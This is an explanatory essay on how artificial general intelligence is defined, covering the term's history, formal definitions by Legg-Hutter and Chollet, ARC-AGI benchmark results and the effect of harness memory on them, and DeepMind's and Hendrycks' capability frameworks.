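# Artificial general intelligence as a technical goal: what it means and whether it is a coherent target

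## What the term AGI means and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle a wide range of tasks at some stated level, usually set by comparison with people. There is no agreed definition more specific than this. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek both name AGI as their goal, and Google DeepMind has published two frameworks for tracking progress towards it. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) described a field still arguing over whether the term has a coherent meaning, while large companies and governments were already making decisions based on it.

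Much of the argument over AGI is about five choices that anyone who defines the term has to make, often without stating them. Some history and vocabulary make these choices easier to follow.

### How the goal got its name

The ambition to build AGI is decades older than the term. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, one of the founding events of AI research, conjectured that people could describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it (quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*). John McCarthy, one of the proposers, granted that the computers of the day might be too weak to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but he thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them (in a passage reproduced by the roboticist Rodney Brooks). In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, predicted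 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024).

The field instead succeeded mostly at single tasks. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, became the symbol of this. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among computer scientists who disliked this narrowing and wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else in the field, since it implied that people with more limited aims were wasting their time. She also points out that some of those limited aims, such as getting computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance.

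Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, was the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper about arms races called *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. He also saw that a machine equal to a person would in practice be worth more than a person, because it would not tire and a factory could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

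Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, did not know of that paper when he came up with the same three words in 2001. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought the title too controversial, and emailed friends for a better one. They rejected "strong AI", partly because it implied that every existing system was "weak" and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to about 2002 and the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 for the suggestion and 2007 for the book.

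The book *Artificial General Intelligence* described AGI not as Gubrud's replacement worker but as a system that has some self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. So the term had two meanings almost from the start, one about doing people's work and one about learning new things. Goertzel never thought the name was perfect. He wrote that no real system will be totally general, though some are more general than others.

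### Some vocabulary

Developers train a large language model on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting model can translate, summarise or write code without separate training for each. Developers call this stage pretraining. They often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web or running a program, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) compares benchmarks to the exams that students sit. A model trained on a benchmark's questions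 can score well without having the ability being tested.

A system's performance (how well it does a task) and its generality (how many different tasks it can do) vary independently. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman and narrow, with the first large language models, which were general and barely articulate. People often conflate performance and generality by picturing a single scale from narrow AI up to AGI and then to superintelligence. Narrow AI performs well at one task or a small family of tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

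*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid of performance and generality. It labels the calculator "No AI". AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is at the top of the narrow column because it beats every human scientist at that task. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is near the bottom of the general column, at about the level of an unskilled person. Superintelligence is the cell for fully general systems whose performance no human can match.

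Two columns may be too few to describe generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades it in five steps, according to how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside the earlier one. Everyday usage has lost the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or a conscious machine.

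### The five choices

Most definitions that compare machines with people fit one template. A system counts as AGI if, after a certain amount of practice and under certain conditions, it does at least as well as certain people on a large enough share of certain tasks. A definition must specify the practice, the conditions, the people, the tasks, and the share of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves three of these five open: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side may have. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by two of the five, the scope of the tasks and whether the system must do them or learn them.

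Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must already be able to do a wide range of tasks or only be able to learn them. Legg's description, as Morris and colleagues report it, was a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The roboticist Murray Shanahan asked for one that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The difference matters even for people, since hardly any adult can fly an aeroplane, set a bone and draft a will, but a great many could learn any one of the three. Shanahan's version is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as learning. For example, a user might type three worked examples into a chat, and the model might copy the pattern but lose it when the chat ends. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) leaves open whether that counts, and adds that a model with broad enough pretraining could appear to learn things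 that it had in effect already covered. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by making the ability to learn new skills one of the tasks. They include it because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use.

Definitions of AGI have come to require fewer kinds of tasks over the years. Minsky's proposed machine would have been able to grease a car, and a later test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with doorknobs and laundry, the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work. There is a decent argument for leaving out physical tasks, since a paralysed physicist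 can still have general intelligence, but the timing suggests that they were also dropped because robots did them poorly. Morris and colleagues count physical skills as making a system more general but don't require them.

How demanding a definition of AGI is depends heavily on which humans the system is compared with. Most adults do not write fluent English, so a system that writes a mediocre English essay outperforms the median adult but not the median fluent writer. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), use "a well-educated adult". One definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires a system to match or exceed the best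 professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the fair objection that "human" alone does not specify a comparator. Definitions also differ on whether the system must equal these people or beat them. Google uses the phrase "at least as capable as humans", while OpenAI uses "outperform".

Test conditions can matter more than anything else on the list. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% there with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because outsiders often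 cannot separate the parts and because people will use the whole system. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

A definition must also specify the conditions under which humans perform. Morris and colleagues point out that the useful comparison for a self-driving car is a driver with modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be on the road. Cost and speed matter too. Science News reported that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, took about $30 of computing per puzzle on an earlier ARC test in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in its expensive one. A system that fixes a software bug in a minute is a different product from one that needs six hours.

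Autonomy is another condition, and definitions handle it differently. OpenAI includes it in the definition ("highly autonomous systems"), whereas Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. Reliability is easy to underrate. If a system gets each step of a job right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). It would still score 90% on a benchmark made of single steps.

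A definition must still settle how many tasks the AI has to perform. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the companies' wordings. Microsoft describes the usual view as AI matching people at "all tasks", while Google and OpenAI write "most", which could mean 51% or 99%. Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure. They expect it to be very high but short of 100%, because individual people also fail at plenty of things and still count as generally intelligent. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

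How a definition of AGI combines scores across abilities matters as much as the score it requires. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and treat a score below the human median on any one of them as a significant weakness. A system at the 95th percentile of people on nine faculties and the 5th percentile on memory would average the 86th percentile. It would meet a definition that requires at least the human median on eight of the ten faculties, but not one that requires it on all ten.

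### One model, opposite verdicts

A model could be better than most doctors at diagnosis from a written case but unable to remember yesterday's patient. Both traits are plausible. One study suggested that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could diagnose better than physicians, and Aguilera Briones reports that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 were critically deficient in long-term memory storage.

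Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on the test conditions. Suppose this model matches practising doctors at diagnosis when tested on a hundred unrelated written cases in one sitting. With the same task, doctors and pass mark, it could fail if the hundred cases arrived over two weeks and half were patients returning because their first treatment did not work. The model would not remember their earlier visits, so it would repeat tests and propose the drug that had just failed. Science News reported a similar problem with real systems, with models comparable to GPT-4 doing far worse than doctors once the tests imitated real working conditions.

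The model also fails if we change the first choice instead and ask whether it can learn the job. To pass, it would have to learn over a month how this hospital works and which of its own early guesses were wrong, even if it did the job well on the first morning.

If the model also writes notes in a file after each consultation and reads them before the next, the verdict on the returning patients may well change back to yes. A fair comparison probably allows notes on both sides, since doctors keep charts too, and few of them could manage two weeks of patients from memory. But someone who wanted to know whether the model itself can remember would object that a test with the file doesn't measure that.

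## Definitions based on success and learning in any environment

Most definitions of AGI start from tasks that people do, but two formal definitions of intelligence do not. In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across every environment that a computer could simulate, and in 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined it as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Legg and Hutter's definition has remained mostly theoretical, while Chollet's led to a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. AI systems' scores on the latest version rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months.

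### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, a survey that Aguilera Briones cites as early evidence of how little the field agreed. They condensed these into one sentence, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They called this universal intelligence because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" to be the standard.

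To turn the sentence into a number, they imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment could be a maze, a chess opponent or a simulated stock market, and nobody tells the agent which one it is in. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

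- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that turns everything it has seen so far into its next action.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can generate, including ones with an element of chance.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter scale rewards so that this total lies between 0 and 1.
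- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score itself.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Equal weights would also leave little to measure, since the No Free Lunch theorem implies, roughly, that all agents would then do equally well on average. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that an agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen so far. Under a standard convention for writing programs, the weights add up to at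 most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, so its universal intelligence is 0.9/4 = 0.225. Agent B scores 0.7 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one, so its universal intelligence is 0.7/4 + 1/32, or about 0.206. Agent A ranks higher even though it fails completely in the complex environment. An unweighted average would put B far ahead, at 0.85 to 0.45.

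The full sum behaves the same way. For any two agents with different scores, there is a level of complexity beyond which all the remaining environments together count for less than the gap between them. The simple environments that dominate the score can still be hard, because "simple" here only means having a short program. The rules of Go fit on a page, but it took decades to write a program that could beat the best players. An agent that does well in most environments with short programs would have to be a very good learner. But many things people want from AI, like running a hospital, happen in environments that would take an enormous program to simulate, and those environments have almost no effect on the score.

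The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had already described. Before each move it considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the whole definition as infeasible for a similar reason, because no system with finite resources could be strong at every computable task. That is a good reason not to expect a perfect score, but universal intelligence has no pass mark, and an agent can neglect nearly all complex environments and lose little of its score. The missing pass mark seems to me the bigger problem for anyone who wants a definition of AGI. The formula ranks agents but doesn't set a score that counts as AGI, and nobody knows what a typical person would score.

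### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute K in general. The argument is easiest to follow for strings of digits. If a program could compute K for every string, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But this search program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it generates the string, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

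Any program that generates an environment gives an upper limit on K, because K can be no greater than the program's length. Ruling out a shorter program is difficult because some of the shorter candidates will still be running, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever finish. Another difficulty is that the sum has infinitely many terms.

Defenders of the measure answer that an ideal can be useful without being computable, and that approximations exist. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness generated random programs in a very small programming language, ran several simple learning agents in the resulting environments, and averaged their rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so a plain average already gives shorter programs more weight. A year earlier, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed an Anytime Universal Intelligence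 Test. Their measure of complexity also counts running time, which makes it computable. The AGI Society describes it as a test for agents of very different levels and speeds, using environments that a program generates. A tester can stop it at any time, and a longer run gives a finer estimate. Neither test has become a standard way to measure large AI models, and Legg and Hutter conceded that "various practical challenges" remained before their definition could produce a usable test.

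The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a very simple environment. The usual reply is a theorem that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Those bits hardly matter for a very complex object. But universal intelligence gives most of its weight to simple environments, and a difference of ten bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy case, switching to a machine that swaps the two complexities lowers agent A's score to about 0.028 and raises agent B's to about 0.272.

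Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. They constructed machines on which the simplest environments punish an agent forever if it ever departs from one particular policy, however foolish that policy is. On such a machine, the policy scores close to the maximum, and an agent that explores sensibly scores terribly. They concluded that universal intelligence, which Hutter had helped invent, is entirely relative to the choice of machine.

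The natural defence, which is to dismiss these machines as contrived and agree on a simple one, still leaves the choice of machine a convention. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to make "contrived" precise by giving less weight to machines that are hard for other machines to imitate, but he proved that no stable weighting of this kind exists. The convention may be harmless if all the sensible candidates rank agents in about the same order, but I know of no proof that they do. Choosing a machine amounts to deciding which environments matter most, a decision that a definition built on human tasks makes explicitly.

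Universal intelligence also doesn't depend on how an agent succeeds. An agent with the solutions to a thousand environments stored in memory gets the same score as one that works them out from scratch, if both collect the same rewards.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at tasks. A developer can raise a system's skill at a fixed task almost without limit by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and neither requires the system to cope with anything new. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization required.

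Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts a task, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. Experience is the information it takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. More exactly, it is the share of the shortest full solution that a learner could not get from the shortest solution to the practice cases. If the practice cases cover everything in the test, generalization difficulty is zero, and a perfect score is no evidence of intelligence.

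Leaving out some weights and averages, Chollet's measure for one task is

efficiency = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both reach full skill (1.0) at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. A system that needs 0.1 of experience has an efficiency of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2, while one that needs 1.0 of experience has an efficiency of 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. If the slower system's developer then adds practice games so similar to the test that generalization difficulty falls to 0.1, the system's skill stays at 1.0 but its efficiency drops to 0.1/(0.2 + 1.0), or about 0.08.

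Goldfeder and colleagues dislike most definitions of AGI, but they see an advantage in definitions based on learning. These have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while definitions based on performance need an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Measurement is harder in practice, because Chollet's formal quantities are again lengths of shortest programs, which cannot be computed, and it is very hard to determine how much relevant knowledge a person or a language model brings to a task. Chollet therefore needed a test that would hold priors and experience roughly constant.

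### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 appeared alongside the 2019 paper. Each task shows a handful of pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so that solvers start with similar prior knowledge. The small number of examples limits experience, and every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests.

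AI systems did poorly on the test for a surprisingly long time. A 2020 competition drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Over that period, developers enormously increased the training data, and the models improved at almost everything else. This is probably the best evidence for Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them.

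The scores rose once systems began to adapt during the test. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's internal settings using the examples in each puzzle before it answers. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles and reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. By November 2026, the best models on ARC Prize's *Results* page had scored 98.5%.

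ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one task or required applying them in sequence. People now needed about 300 seconds per task. A month later, o3 scored 3%, against an average of 60% for ordinary people, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The top score in that year's competition was 24%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) connected this result with a broader move towards systems that refine their solution to each task over repeated attempts.

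A year later the benchmark was nearly solved. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private tasks, one of four teams above the 85% needed for the grand prize. Contestants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which had no such limits, scored 95.8%.

The foundation describes its tests as 100% solvable by humans, but for ARC-AGI-2 this means that at least two people solved each task. The average person scored 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. A system could therefore beat the average person and still fall well short of 100%.

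They need care on the machine side too, because developers found a way to raise ARC scores through specialised practice. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, little in the private test is new to the model, so generalization difficulty falls even though no test task has leaked. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's correct mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt contained neither the mapping nor the name of the test. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that raised its score. But Faisal also reported a score of 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 for a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its developers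 had trained from scratch. A model that small can hardly have much general knowledge, so specialised practice probably raises scores considerably.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, form a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

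The designers tried to block the shortcuts that had weakened the earlier tests. They left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They checked that a program pressing buttons at random for a million steps could not get past any level after the tutorial. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical use of program length, which also appears in Legg's and Chollet's formulas.

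Scoring depends on the number of moves, which stands in for the experience a player needs. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more moves than the human baseline. That baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. It leaves out people who gave up, so it is harder to match than it sounds. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

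The first results were very low. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September were 62.7% and 99.9%.

### What the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% means

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. Both harnesses run the same model, so the gap in scores comes from the difference in memory.

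OpenAI had complained about this in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play simple games when it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness at the time, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

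Astra's results fit this explanation. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did best at the maximum setting. That is what one would expect if the model was using much of its reasoning to recover things it had already worked out. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

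Later models show the same gap, though its size varies. The figures below come from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter is closer to the conditions under which people took the test, because the human testers had no notepad but remembered what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize still has reason to keep the standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same interface and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, and Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra. So 99.9% is the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, and 62.7% of whether it can do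 so with its own notes as its only memory.

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. In July, Zeng and colleagues used a harness called Schema to raise existing models' scores on the public games to about 99% without changing the models. They also reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result, which helped somewhat. Schema has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In Chollet's terms, part of Schema's method for learning the game is a prior that people supplied. The adapter supplies no such method, so Astra's result is stronger evidence about the model.

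Simon Frieder's competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), falls somewhere in between. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code while they play. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. Its model did not train on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its files and its current context. Whether that counts as learning depends on whether the skill has to end up inside the model, which is a question about continual learning.

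### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra did better than people on ARC Prize's own measure, using fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

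ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, and it had warned when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not prove a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The games test a narrow sample of those skills. They are small and deterministic, with fixed goals and few possible moves, while most human skills involve other people, incomplete information and goals that change. Failing ARC-AGI-3 was good evidence that a system did not meet the definition, but a system can pass without being tested on most of the skills the definition covers.

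The score counts moves in the game, but not the computing between moves or the training beforehand. The Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula also puts priors in the denominator, and Astra's priors include an immense amount of text and practice. ARC Prize's account of the results doesn't include the number of similar games in the model's training. If there were many, some of the model's apparent efficiency came from experience that the score doesn't count. People also have uncounted priors, from evolution and childhood, so it is unclear whether counting everything would favor the model or people.

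Astra's notes from the games are some evidence that it did more than recall its training. It invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. In a separate setup with a code interpreter, it built a maze solver for one game, added combat rules when guards appeared, and then modelled the guards' patrols. Astra could have learned this general approach in training, but it still had to discover each game's rules during play.

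The foundation plans to keep making harder tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target that requires new versions as AI advances. Chollet has given a stopping point, saying that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Without a stopping point, no score could ever establish AGI. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, may not fit Chollet's rule well. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas, which most people seldom do on demand.

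## Definitions based on matching human cognitive abilities

The ARC tests measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. That is an important human ability, but someone who had it and could not recognise faces, follow a conversation or remember last week would need constant help. Three frameworks try to cover human thinking more fully. Google DeepMind published one in 2023 and another in March 2026. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published the other, *A Definition of AGI*, in October 2025. It gives each system a score from 0% to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI.

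### Levels of AGI

The 2023 framework compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, and grades it by the percentage of them it can match. Morris and colleagues give these levels and examples of narrow systems at each:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that followed typed instructions |
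| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold |

A general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. They think Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier definitions meant, while OpenAI's definition fits Exceptional AGI better. Two people who agree on everything a system can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI if they have different levels in mind.

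The framework sets no requirements for how a system works, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Nor does anyone have to be using it. Morris and colleagues require only demonstrated ability, because laws or safety concerns could keep a capable system off the market for years. They acknowledge that a system can perform worse in use than it could in principle. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people found it too hard to write instructions that produced its best images.

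Morris and colleagues set no figure for "most", and the choice can change a system's grade. Suppose a system took a test of 100 tasks and reached the 50th percentile on 92 of them, the 90th on 60 and the 99th on 30. The system is Competent if "most" means nine tasks in ten, but Expert if it means a simple majority. The framework also has no actual test, though Morris and colleagues say a good one would include tasks that people value, even if they are awkward to score, and that testers would keep adding new ones. A system that passed most of the test at some level, including the new tasks, would earn that level, even though it might still fail at something too specialised to matter.

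The comparison group also changes from task to task. A system has to match the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounting. No person matches the median professional in all these fields, so a Competent AGI would have a much wider range of skills than any human.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of one well-educated adult, rather than all such adults combined. They leave out specialised professional knowledge because they want to measure general abilities.

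The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at imagining how a flat pattern folds into a cube, but are less reliably good at spelling. The theory therefore groups rotation and folding under a broad ability called visual processing. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one now follow this scheme.

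Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth ten points each. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
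| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
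| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each row combines several narrower tests. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, and half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples). It got nothing for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game where the player learns the rule only from being told whether each move was right. Four of the ten points for memory retrieval are for not making things up, and both models got none of them. For example, one question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought one.

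These scores are out of date. ARC's puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning, and OpenAI's models have become much better at them since 2025, so a newer model would probably score higher on that row.

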